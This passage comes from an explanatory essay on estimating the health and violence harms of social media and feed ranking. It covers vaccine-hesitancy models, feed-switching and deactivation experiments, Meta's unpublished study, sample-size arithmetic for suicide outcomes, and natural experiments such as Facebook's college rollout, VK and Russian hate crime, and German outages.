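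The corrected number may be too low, even if everything else in the model is right. Equation 8 relates exposure on one day to vaccinations on the next. But in SIRVA a person who becomes unwilling never becomes willing again, so the tweets also prevent vaccinations on every later day.

Suppose tweets turn 1,000 willing people against the vaccine, and 1 percent of willing people get a dose each day. Equation 8 includes only the ten who would have been vaccinated the next day. Over 100 days, about 634 of the 1,000 would have been vaccinated.

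The researchers also ran the whole model with exposure set to zero in every county. This simulation, which does include the lasting effect, gave 980,000 additional vaccinations. In 2024 they presented its closeness to their main method's 750,000 as support for that method. The appendix to the revision still gives 980,000, which is now 70 times the revised main estimate. One would expect a gap of roughly that size between a next-day effect and a lasting one over 192 days, so the agreement in 2024 may have been a coincidence. At the same death rate, 980,000 refusals would mean about 560 deaths.

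The estimate of 560 deaths is not necessarily better, because it assumes that hesitancy is permanent and so exaggerates the lasting effect. People change their minds back, and many who were wary in March 2021 had been vaccinated by the autumn. The size of the toll remains unsettled, since the model gives either 8 or 560 deaths depending on how long a tweet's influence lasts. Even the larger number of refusals is less than 0.3 percent of the population, so a fairly small local influence missing from the model could account for all of them.

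The article estimates "at least" 545 cases and 8 deaths. Two omissions support that wording. The calculation stops in August 2021, although people who stayed unvaccinated remained at higher risk through the following winter, and it leaves out anyone the refusers infected. However, the calculation also overstates the risk for some people. It applies the death rate for the whole period from February to August, 57 per 100,000, even to someone who turned against the vaccine in July and faced only a few weeks of that risk.

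### Infections passed on to other people

SIRVA contains equations for transmission, but the researchers did not use them to calculate deaths. They multiplied the number of refusals by a fixed risk, which assumes that no refuser infected anyone else. If each additional case led to an average of 0.8 further cases (an invented figure), and so on, each original case would result in five cases, including the original. Eight deaths would become 40, assuming the people infected later had the same risk of dying. If each case led to more than one other, infections would grow until immunity or caution stopped them, and simple multiplication could not estimate the deaths.

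DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation*, simulated these chains directly. The team, which also included Menczer, used Twitter data from 341 US counties that together had about 64 percent of the country's voters. They proceeded as follows:

1. They classed users as misinformed if they had shared links to sources that the ratings company NewsGuard scored as unreliable.
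2. They classed other users as misinformed if enough of the accounts they retweeted were misinformed. The number required, from 1 to 20, represents people's resilience.
3. They built a network of about 20 million simulated people, matched to each county's voting record and share of misinformed users, and used cell phone data to decide who met whom. Each person had 25 contacts on average.
4. They infected 100 misinformed people and followed the epidemic for 100 days.

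The main comparison is between a population in which one misinformed Twitter contact is enough to misinform a person and one in which it takes 20. In the first, an additional 14 percent of the population caught the disease, a relative increase of 32 percent. These figures imply that about 58 percent of people were infected in the first population and about 44 percent in the second. Infections in the first population also peaked about two weeks earlier, with six times the share of people infected at the peak (roughly 11 percent instead of 2). Scaled up to the whole country, the difference is nearly 47 million infections and more than $143 billion in health care costs.

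DeVerna and colleagues present this as a bound on the harm because they set the important quantities to extremes. In the simulation, a misinformed person is certain to catch the virus from an infected contact within a day, while an ordinary person has a 1 percent chance. The researchers call these values "somewhat arbitrary". An infected person with 25 misinformed contacts would infect all 25 on the first day. In reality, many people who share unreliable articles still wear masks or get vaccinated, and many who never share any do neither.

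The one-exposure assumption is just as extreme. *Epidemiological models in health misinformation propagation of Mpox conversations* notes that, unlike with a disease, people can see a claim repeatedly without becoming "infected", and that they think about whether to share it. The simulation also assumes that misinformation causes risky behavior, which is the link SIRVA is meant to estimate, and it extends the pattern among Twitter users to everyone in a county, including people who have never used the site.

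The 14 percent result is not a strict upper limit either. It uses 25 contacts, but when DeVerna and colleagues varied the number of contacts between 5 and 25 in a supplement to the preprint, the additional share infected was largest somewhere in between. The study gives no death toll. Multiplying the 47 million infections by a death rate would give a figure in the hundreds of thousands, based on a scenario that the researchers chose because it was the worst they could construct.

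The simulation is more useful for showing who bears the risk. In a simplified version, half of the population was misinformed and three times as easy to infect as the other half. Infections peaked on day 22 instead of day 60, and an additional 29 percent of the whole population caught the disease, including people who had followed all the health advice. When misinformed people mixed mainly with one another, everyone else was safer, at least for a fairly contagious disease, but more of the misinformed group could become infected.

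Real hospital records also suggest that vaccine refusal endangers other people. In an Italian study, Giaccherini matched vaccine-related tweets from 2013 to 2018 with vaccination coverage and hospital stays in each municipality. A 10 percentage point increase in anti-vaccine sentiment lowered coverage of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine by 0.43 points and led to 2.1 additional hospitalizations per 100,000 residents among vulnerable groups, such as newborns too young for the vaccine. Because these patients did not fall ill through their own refusal, the hospitalization figure estimates harm passed on by other people, using observed data rather than a simulation.

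The Italian study also accounts for local influences differently from SIRVA, by using the opinions of friends of friends on Twitter, who have no direct connection to a user but can affect the user's views through a shared friend. This guards against the effects of local politics better than a starting level of hesitancy does, but it fails if the friends of friends are reacting to the same news or politicians. A 10-point swing in sentiment is also large, and the study covers hospital stays and costs, not deaths.

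### Ranking as a missing term

None of these models includes the software that chose which tweets people saw. In SIRVA, the retweet counts partly reflect Twitter's ranking, because users mostly retweet what appears in their feeds. The counts also reflect whom users followed and what their friends passed on. The estimate of 8 deaths therefore compares Twitter with and without anti-vaccine tweets, under the same ranking.

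As with the Facebook estimate, isolating the effect of the ranking would require estimating each county's exposure under a specified alternative. If a newest-first feed would have produced 80 percent of the actual exposure in every county, the ranking would account for a fifth of the corrected total, or about 2,800 refusals and 1.6 deaths. If it would have produced 110 percent, the ranking would have prevented about 1,400 refusals. Nothing in the data supports one assumption over the other.

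Li and Gao describe the recommendation algorithm as an "unobserved factor" in most research on how false news spreads. *Social Physics* (2026) similarly argues that models of social behavior should treat content, users and algorithms as a single network. It is fairly easy to add an algorithm to a simulation. *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (2025) simulated how users adopt misinformation under several kinds of recommendation system. A system that favored popular posts repeatedly over-recommended misinformation once the misinformation had caught on. Two other systems reduced its spread, one by recommending items similar to those a user had liked and the other by recommending items that appealed to the same users.

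Those results depend partly on the assumption that misinformation is more engaging than ordinary news, and none of the simulated systems is Twitter's. But they show that the direction of the effect can depend on how posts are ranked, so a model of deaths can't assume that ranking made things worse. Researchers have to change real users' feeds and record what those users then see to get the missing exposure figure.

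## Experiments that change the feed or switch it off

Researchers can measure the effect of a ranking by randomly assigning some real users a different one. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, in their distrust of doctors, moods, friends and anything else that might explain a later difference. Both groups also use the same platform at the same time, with much the same posts available. If one group ends up less willing to be vaccinated or more depressed, by more than chance would produce, the change in the feed caused the difference.

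The difference between the groups includes every effect of changing the feed. People with a less absorbing feed spend less time on it and may sleep more or watch more television, so the result doesn't show whether the harm came from the posts or from the time spent on them. Still, these experiments come closer than any other method to isolating the effect of the ranking.

### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

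Andrew Guess and a large team, working with Meta, ran the best-known experiment of this kind during the 2020 US election. From September 24 to December 23, they gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first, and left a comparison group with the usual ranking. IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, summarizes the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023).

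Users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Guess and colleagues found no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarization.

The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one, so the chronological feed's share was 69 percent higher (1 / 0.591 = 1.69). But if people scrolled through 30 percent fewer posts in the chronological feed (an invented figure), they would see only 18 percent more untrustworthy posts.

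If health misinformation followed the same pattern, Facebook's ranking showed people less of it than a chronological feed would have. But the study classed content as untrustworthy if it came from an account with two or more reports against it. On Facebook in early 2021, mainstream stories that no fact-checker had flagged accounted for most of the estimated drop in vaccination intentions. A measure based on an account's record would miss most of those stories, and the ranking could have been promoting them while demoting accounts with repeated reports.

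### The 63 emergency changes

The comparison group's feed also changed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. In separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24 percent from November 3, 2020, to March 8, 2021.

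Readers could therefore have concluded that Facebook's everyday ranking suppresses misinformation, when part of the suppression came from emergency measures that the company later withdrew. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their article that a different ranking might have given different results, but readers could not have learned from this general caveat that the ranking had changed partway through.

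If the emergency changes cut the untrustworthy share by 24 percent for the whole experiment, the share under the ordinary ranking would have been roughly 0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological feed's, or 22 percent lower. The changes probably affected only the last 51 of the 91 days, in which case it would have been about 32 percent lower. Both estimates still favor the ordinary ranking over the chronological feed, but by less than the experiment measured.

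That calculation mixes two definitions of untrustworthy content, because Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets instead of reports against accounts. They also note that false claims about the election may have surged at the time, which would have hidden some of the changes' effect. If the true reduction was more than 41 percent throughout, the ordinary ranking would have shown a larger share of untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did.

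The dispute shows a weakness of any experiment that uses a company's current ranking as its comparison. Guess and colleagues followed good practice by registering their plan in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could adjust its ranking to look better while researchers were studying it, although they don't claim that Meta did so in 2020.

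### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Academics can run feed experiments without the company's help if the platform lets users choose their own feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

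Before the experiment, 76 percent of the participants used the ranked feed and 24 percent used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for chronological-feed users and of switching it off for ranked-feed users. The table gives the effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people differ from one another. Only the two effects marked with an asterisk are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

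| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Switching the ranking algorithm on moved people's views to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. The likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and posts from those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who spent seven weeks on the ranked feed ended up with 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who never switched.

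Experiments that switch off a ranked feed can miss health harm that the ranking has already caused. Suppose that in 2020 a ranking led someone to follow an account that campaigns against vaccines. Moving that person to a chronological feed in 2021 would not remove the account, so an experiment could find no effect of the ranking even if it was the reason the person refused a vaccine. The null results from Facebook and Instagram have the same problem, because the participants had already used a ranked feed for years.

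The asymmetry may also be due to differences between the groups of users. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but the groups may also have differed in personality, which the researchers could not check. About 15 percent of participants said they had not mostly kept to their assigned feed, which would tend to shrink the measured effects.

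The wellbeing results were not statistically significant, but they make a large average effect on life satisfaction over seven weeks unlikely in either direction. The 95 percent intervals implied by the published p-values run from roughly 0.04 SD better to 0.10 SD worse for switching the algorithm on, and from 0.03 SD better to 0.05 SD worse for switching it off. The experiment can't rule out a small average harm from switching the algorithm on, or serious harm to a few people.

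A seven-week experiment might also give a different result at another time of year. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model of whom people retweet to estimate the effect of a chronological feed in different months. In the model, the chronological feed reduces engagement on average, as in the real experiments, but increases it in about a third of the months. The model assumes that users of the chronological feed see only influential accounts they have already retweeted, so it leaves out new accounts they discover.

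### Re-ranking one kind of post

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things about what users see at once. On X, the chronological feed contained far more posts from news organizations than the algorithmic feed, fewer from activists and fewer with large numbers of likes. If some of these changes help people and others harm them, the average effect could be near zero even though each change matters. Li and Gao point out that outside researchers running field experiments can't alter individual components of a platform's algorithm.

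Outsiders can alter a feed with a browser extension that intercepts it as it loads, has a language model classify the posts, and moves some of them up or down before the user sees them. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes several projects of this kind, including one that let people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom. Gauthier and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment on X in which researchers used an extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and partisan hostility up or down. This changed how people felt about the opposing party, whereas the changes tested in the Facebook study and the X feed experiment had not done so.

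An equivalent health experiment would move vaccine-skeptical or self-harm posts down the feed and leave the rest in order. It would estimate the effect of a specific change a company could make, and the browser extension could record exactly which posts each person saw. But participants would still have to be volunteers who use the platform in a desktop browser and agree to install the extension, which would probably exclude many of the teenagers and distrustful people who matter most for this question.

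Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build feeds for its users. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one such feed, which shows academic papers. The feed's creators can randomly assign users to different algorithms without Bluesky's involvement, but they still have to build a feed people want to use. One algorithm can also affect another's results, for example when both learn from what all the users do.

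Samples can be much larger when a platform cooperates. In *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), researchers randomly divided 2,141,267 users of the Chinese app WeChat into three groups for two weeks. One group got articles chosen by an algorithm. The other two got articles shared by their contacts, and only one of these groups was shown who had shared them. The study therefore compares the algorithm with sharing among contacts, which may be closer than a chronological feed to how people encountered health rumors before ranked feeds existed.

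*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) uses a third alternative, a feed of randomly selected posts, and separates two ways it could reduce the sharing of toxic posts. Users could behave differently on the platform, or they could use it less. In a simulation based on the experiment, changed behavior explained the reduction among toxic users even when 60 percent of the feed was random. When at least 80 percent was random, the reduction was large but came mainly from lower engagement. A company could therefore report less harm from a new ranking when users had only become bored and left. Leaving might help them, or they might move to another app.

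### Paying people to leave

Deactivation experiments pay people to stop using a platform altogether. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran two before the 2020 election, one on Facebook and one on Instagram, and published the effects on mood in 2025. The treatment groups deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and the control groups for only the first of those weeks.

Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations relative to the control group, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook improvement would move a person from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. The Instagram result fits the common worry about young women, but exploratory results can easily arise by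 chance because researchers can divide a sample in many ways.

The magazine Reason (2025) criticized claims that these results prove serious harm. The Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, and the effect on anxiety alone was not clear for either platform. Leaving Facebook did significantly reduce depression. The average of the six separate effects was 0.038 SD, roughly equivalent to 3.8 percent of people moving up to "often" when asked how frequently they feel happy.

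These are fair points about the size of the average effect, but the design could also have understated it. Everybody in the control group took a week off Facebook, and the comparison would miss any lasting benefit from that week. Six weeks away also can't undo years of use. On the other hand, leaving Facebook may help more than usual in the last weeks of a bitter election, so the gain might be smaller at other times.

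Deactivation measures the effect of the whole platform, not the ranking alone. The X experiment found no sign that switching off only the ranking improves wellbeing, which hints that the ranking may not be the main reason people feel better when they leave. But the X experiment studied a different platform in a different year and measured wellbeing differently.

The experience of one person who leaves also doesn't show what would happen if everybody left. Someone who quits alone may miss invitations, but if their friends quit too, they might call one another instead. Meta has found this kind of discrepancy in its own tests. According to a company presentation from December 2018, quoted in a court exhibit published by the FTC, the US consumer protection and competition agency, randomized tests underestimated how much ads in the feed affect engagement. The effect was larger when the company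 gave everyone more ads, because people's use of Facebook depends on what their friends do.

Most deactivation studies come from the United States and Western Europe. *Deactivation Experiment*, a page from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a plan for a global experiment on reducing social media use, following pilots with 894 people in three countries. Researchers badly need evidence from other regions to assess claims about mob violence, since much of the reported violence took place outside the countries they have studied most.

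### Meta's unpublished study

Meta ran its own deactivation study. The study's existence became public in a lawsuit by US school districts, through Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief filed on November 21. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports the brief's main allegations.

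In 2020, in a project called Mercury, Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effect of leaving Facebook. According to internal documents quoted in the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then stopped further work and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One member of the research staff reportedly said the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another reportedly compared staying silent to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

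Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its methodology was flawed, and that the plaintiffs rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". The internal documents were not public when Insurance Journal reported the allegations.

Meta's objection about the media narrative is serious. In a drug trial, a placebo keeps patients from knowing which treatment they got, but people who quit Facebook know they have quit. If they have read that it makes users miserable, they may expect to feel better without it and then report that they do. This objection applies to every deactivation study that relies on self-reported mood, including the one by Allcott and colleagues. Their control group had also quit for a week, so both groups had some experience of leaving, but only the treatment group was still away at the end. Expectations would matter much less for an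 outcome such as hospital admissions.

Meta's result is in the same direction as the published research, so there is no particular reason to think it was a fluke. But the reported extracts give no effect sizes, and one week is a short time.

### Why no experiment has measured deaths

Suicides are so rare that these experiments would hardly ever record one. At 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, roughly the US rate, the 4,965 participants in the X experiment would have had about 0.09 over seven weeks. Even the 2.1 million people in the WeChat experiment would have had only about 12 in two weeks, spread over three groups.

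The standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups, when the outcome is rare, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks of death in the two groups, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (its "power"). If a ranking raises the suicide rate by 20 percent, from 14 to 16.8 per 100,000, each group needs about 3.1 million people for a full year. The experiment would then compare roughly 430 suicides in one group with 520 in the other. Smaller effects require far larger groups:

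| Increase in suicides | People needed per group for one year |
|---|---|
| 50% | 560,000 |
| 20% | 3.1 million |
| 10% | 11.8 million |
| 5% | 46 million |

A 5 percent increase in suicides among 200 million users would mean 1,400 additional deaths a year, and an experiment with 20 million people could easily miss an increase that size.

Only the platforms can run tests of this size, and they do. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, Facebook has shown no ads to a random 0.5 percent of its nearly 3 billion users since 2013. That is about 15 million people. If Facebook had given a group that size a different ranking, and someone could count the deaths, one year would be enough to detect a change of about 6 percent in a suicide rate of 14 per 100,000. But outside researchers can't link the company's records of which accounts were in which group to death certificates,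 which are held elsewhere.

Researchers measure mood rather than deaths, and a change in average mood is a poor guide to how many deaths are prevented or caused. Suppose that mood follows a bell curve and that only people more than three SD below the average are at serious risk. If leaving Facebook lifts everyone by only 0.060 SD, the number below that line falls by 18 percent, from about 13.5 to 11.1 per 10,000. But the same published average could come entirely from contented people becoming slightly happier, while those at risk stay the same or isolated people who lose their only company get worse.

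Vaccination is easier to study because it is common and health agencies record it. An experiment could randomly vary feed ranking by district and compare vaccination rates, much as researchers have done with health advertising. Feed trials on Facebook, Instagram and X measured political outcomes, platform use and wellbeing, so they don't estimate the effect of ranking on vaccination.

### Logging what the algorithm could have shown

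In July 2026, Athey and colleagues proposed a way to get causal estimates from a platform's ordinary operation. Many recommendation systems involve chance. When two videos compete for the same place in a feed, a small random element in the software, or one of the company's many tests, may determine which one appears. Athey and colleagues call each such choice a "micro experiment" on a single person. Companies usually lose the information from these experiments because they don't keep a suitable record of the video the user could have seen but didn't.

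Athey and colleagues would have the platform record two additional things:

1. at least one item that the system could have shown but did not
2. the probability of showing that item relative to the probability of showing the one that appeared.

They call the resulting data "logged counterfactual exposures". With these, an analyst can limit the comparison to people who could have seen either kind of item. If the system was equally likely to show each one, the effect of a vaccine-skeptical video on vaccination is:

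effect = E[Y | skeptical shown, other withheld] − E[Y | other shown, skeptical withheld]

Y is 1 if the person later gets vaccinated and 0 if not, and E means the average. An invented example with 10,000 people shows what the record of withheld items adds:

| The two candidate videos | People | Vaccinated if shown a skeptical video | Vaccinated if shown another video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both skeptical | 1,000 | 30% | – |
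| One of each | 2,000 | 59% | 60% |
| Neither skeptical | 7,000 | – | 80% |

An ordinary log records only what people saw. Of the 2,000 people who saw a skeptical video, 44.5 percent got vaccinated, compared with 77.5 percent of the 8,000 who did not, so the video appears to lower vaccination by 33 percentage points. Nearly all of that gap arises because the system shows skeptical videos to people who already distrust vaccines. In the middle row, where chance alone decided which half of the people saw each kind of video, the effect is one point. The analyst doesn't need to measure anyone's distrust, because average distrust is the same in both halves of the row.

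If the system is more likely to show one of the two videos than the other, the analyst weights each person by one divided by the probability of being shown the video they saw. Someone who saw a video with a 20 percent chance of appearing counts five times, and someone who saw one with an 80 percent chance counts 1.25 times.

The method works only if the system chooses partly at random. It fails if the system always shows the top-scoring video, even if the log records the runner-up. When a company has not stored the probabilities, an analyst can sometimes estimate them by rerunning the system many times, but Athey and colleagues warn that recommendation systems may change too often for later reruns to be valid. They also recommend leaving out people who were almost certain to be shown one kind of item, because what they saw hardly varied by chance. In a study of self-harm content, this could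 exclude users whose feeds contain little else.

The result is also an effect of the content itself, so estimating the effect of the ranking would still require figures for how often people would see that content in an alternative feed. Each micro experiment covers only one position in one feed, so it might miss harm that builds up over hundreds of videos.

Using a platform's ordinary logs to estimate deaths would not require a purpose-built experiment, but it would still require data on millions of people. A large platform has enough users, and its logs already record clicks and viewing time. Someone would have to link those logs to vaccination records or death certificates, with privacy safeguards, before the method could be used to estimate how many deaths a recommendation had caused.

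## Natural experiments with outages, rollouts and rule changes

A natural experiment uses an outside event, such as an outage or a staggered launch, in place of random assignment. Few researchers can randomly assign millions of people to different feeds, but platforms have launched in some places before others, gone down without warning and changed their rules on known dates. Researchers can then compare whole colleges, towns or age groups, often using existing records of crimes or deaths. If they count everyone in a place, they also capture harm that users pass on to non-users. Because the event wasn't assigned at random, each study depends on an assumption about why it reached some people and not others.

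### Comparing changes instead of levels

The most common design, difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that an event affected with the change over the same period in places it did not. Suppose that one college gets access to a social network between two surveys and another does not. These are the invented shares of students with depression:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
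| College with the network | 25% | 29% | +4 points |
| College without it | 22% | 24% | +2 points |

The 4-point rise at the first college includes the effect of anything else that happened to students that year, such as a worse job market. The 2-point rise at the other college is an estimate of that effect, which leaves 4 − 2 = 2 points for the network. The first college started with more depression, but this doesn't bias the result, because the method uses only changes.

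The estimate is correct only if the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without the network, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. If depression at the first college would have risen by 3 points anyway, the true effect is 1 point, and a reader could not detect the mistake from the table.

### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted colleges in stages, and students needed an email address from an admitted college to join. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, worked out when Facebook launched at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses collected from 2000 to 2008 in a national survey of students' health.

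Facebook's arrival at a college raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15, calculated from the published standard error). Braghieri and colleagues equate this with a rise in the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 percent, or with about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Diagnoses of depression and the use of antidepressants also rose among the students judged most prone to mental illness from characteristics such as age and gender. A change in how students answer questions about their mood would not easily explain those increases.

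The parallel trends assumption is the weakest part of the study, because Facebook launched first at more selective colleges, whose students were wealthier and already had worse mental health. Braghieri and colleagues checked the eight semesters before each launch and found no sign that mental health trends already differed between the colleges. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time because they enrolled in different years, and found that the effect grew with exposure. This comparison is fairly convincing, because anything that affected everyone at the college equally can't explain the difference.

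A staggered launch creates another problem, because colleges that already have Facebook can serve as the comparison for colleges that have just got it. Suppose Facebook raises depression by 2 points at a new college and, in the same year, by a further 1 point at a college that joined earlier. Subtracting one from the other gives an effect of 1 point, half the true figure. Braghieri and colleagues repeated the analysis with four newer methods that avoid such comparisons, and again found harm that increased over time.

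They also calculate that Facebook could account for about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. Its arrival raised the share reporting severe depression by 2.96 percentage points, and the total rise was about 12.15 points. The calculation assumes that Facebook affected students in 2019 as it had in 2005, and that its effect did not build up with use, although the study's own results suggest that it did. The survey asked about suicidal thoughts and attempts but could not record deaths, so the 24 percent figure should not be applied to the rise in student suicides.

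The results also don't measure the effect of ranking, because early Facebook had little to rank. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the site then had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content. The post also mentions that the US Surgeon General's advisory on social media and young people cites the study. The study is weak evidence about TikTok, though it is good evidence about what happens when a social network comes to a campus.

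The effect was larger for students who lived off campus or did not belong to fraternities or sororities. Braghieri and colleagues think that Facebook, which had no feed at the time, made it easier for students to compare themselves unfavorably with their peers. If they are right, some of the harm from social media occurs without a recommendation system, and a chronological feed would not remove it. The effect on severe depression (0.07 SD) was about as large as the effect on feeling depressed in an earlier randomized deactivation experiment (0.09 SD).

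### Broadband rollouts

Researchers can use the same approach when fast internet reaches some areas before others. Braghieri and colleagues cite a 2022 study in Italy by Donati and others, which found that access to high-speed internet increased mental disorders among young adults.

Broadband also lets teenagers play online games late into the night, watch pornography or find a support group, so even a perfect estimate of its effect on mental health would not show how much social media contributed. If broadband adds 3 mental disorders per 1,000 young adults, social media could be responsible for 1 and games for the other 2, or social media could have caused 5 while other uses of the internet prevented 2.

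If a study measures diagnoses, faster internet might also help people recognize their symptoms and find a doctor, which would make mental health look worse than it was. Suicide records would avoid that problem, but researchers would still have to separate the effects of social media from those of everything else people do online.

### Using an outside cause of exposure

An instrumental variable is an outside cause that exposes some people or places more than others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Suppose that a social network's first users happened to come from one group of cities, and that those cities are otherwise just like another group. Years later, 30 percent of residents use the network in the first group and 20 percent in the other. The first group has 5.5 hate crimes a year per 100,000 people, compared with 5.0 in the other. The estimate is:

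effect = difference in outcome / difference in exposure = (5.5 − 5.0) / (30 − 20) = 0.05

Each additional percentage point of use therefore adds 0.05 crimes. Hateful people may be more likely to use the network, but this doesn't bias the estimate because the calculation doesn't compare users with non-users.

The method works only if the outside cause affects the outcome solely through exposure, a condition called the exclusion restriction. If the first users also brought home extremist pamphlets that caused 0.2 of the extra 0.5 crimes, the true effect of 10 points of use is 0.3 crimes. This kind of error gets much larger when the outside cause barely changes exposure. If the groups' use differed by only 1 point instead of 10, the same 0.2 crimes would add 2 crimes to the estimated effect of a 10-point increase in use.

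### VK and hate crime in Russia

Pavel Durov, a student at Saint Petersburg State University, launched VK, Russia's main social network, in October 2006. At first, people could join only through a student forum at the university. His fellow students came from all over the country, and their friends and relatives at home joined early. In *Social Media and Xenophobia*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) used the number of Durov's fellow students from each city as an instrument for how many people there used VK in 2011.

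They then looked at hate crimes recorded by SOVA, a Russian nonprofit, from 2007 to 2015. In the cities where Rodina, a nationalist party, had the most support in 2003, a 10 percent increase in VK use raised the number of victims by 21.7 percent. There was no significant effect in the cities where Rodina had the least support. The effect was stronger for crimes with several perpetrators, which suggests that VK helped people who already hated minorities find one another and organize.

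The 21.7 percent figure applies to the most nationalist cities in the data and would be badly misleading as an average for Russia. Across all cities, the researchers found no consistent evidence of an effect, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. Cities that voted for Rodina may also have differed from others in ways unrelated to nationalism, such as how many migrants lived there, and those differences could explain why VK had more effect in them.

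The instrument is fairly good. Cities with more interest in technology might send more students to a leading university, but they would probably do so every year, so Bursztyn and colleagues adjusted for the number of students from each city who were several years older or younger than Durov. The remaining variation comes mostly from chance differences in how many students from each city studied at the same time as him. The exclusion restriction would fail if those students influenced hate crime at home in some other way, which seems unlikely.

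SOVA might have heard about more crimes in cities where people discussed them on VK. If so, the effect should be larger in small cities, which have fewer newspapers, and should grow as VK spread. The researchers found neither pattern. They also found no significant increase in the most nationalist cities from 2004 to 2006, before VK could have had an effect, though the records for those years are incomplete.

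The team also tested whether VK changed people's opinions, using a survey method that lets people admit to xenophobia without being identified. More than 4,000 people saw a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with. For a random part of the sample, the list included an extra statement about disliking some ethnicities. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share of people who agree with that statement. The share estimated this way was about 38 percent, compared with 33 percent when the researchers asked directly. A 10 percent increase in VK use raised it by 9.5 percentage points. That seems very large for such a small change in use, and the estimate is not precise, but it suggests that VK persuaded some people as well as connecting those who already agreed.

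The study compares cities with more and fewer VK users, so it does not isolate the effect of VK's ranking. It measures the number of victims and gives no separate estimate for killings.

### Outages and attacks on refugees in Germany

An outage shuts a platform down for everyone at once, without warning, and rarely because of events in a particular town. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2020) used outages to study attacks on refugees in Germany. An early version of the research covered 3,335 attacks over two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook Fueled Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany, New Research Suggests*.

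Müller and Schwarz found that when anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook increased, crimes against refugees increased more in towns with heavy social media use than in similar towns with less. That alone doesn't show that the posts caused the crimes. A news story about a crime by a refugee might provoke both the posts and the attacks, perhaps more strongly in the kind of town where many people use Facebook.

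The outages help to separate the two explanations. Suppose that heavy-use towns have 12 attacks in a week of intense anti-refugee posting and 7 in a quiet week, while light-use towns have 7 in both. Intense posting is then associated with 5 extra attacks in heavy-use towns. If Facebook goes down during an intense week, but people can still see the news on television, and the heavy-use towns have only 7 attacks, the 5 extra attacks probably depended on Facebook.

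Those figures are invented, but the actual result was similar. *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, in Müller and Schwarz's 2019 draft, reports that the outages "fully undo" the correlation between social media and hate crime. Heavy-use towns no longer had additional attacks during outages, though attacks did not necessarily stop altogether. The draft also reports that the effect was weaker when other news distracted people, and that posts on subjects other than refugees had no such effect. Both results fit the explanation that people were reacting to the anti-refugee posts.

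The biggest weakness is that an outage might only delay an attack. Bursztyn and colleagues, in their work on VK, point out that the German results could reflect attackers choosing days with more hateful content, with no change in the total number of attacks over a longer period. If an outage leads a group to attack a refugee shelter a week later than planned, the attack would appear to have been prevented. To estimate how many attacks Facebook caused, researchers would also have to count attacks in the weeks after an outage.

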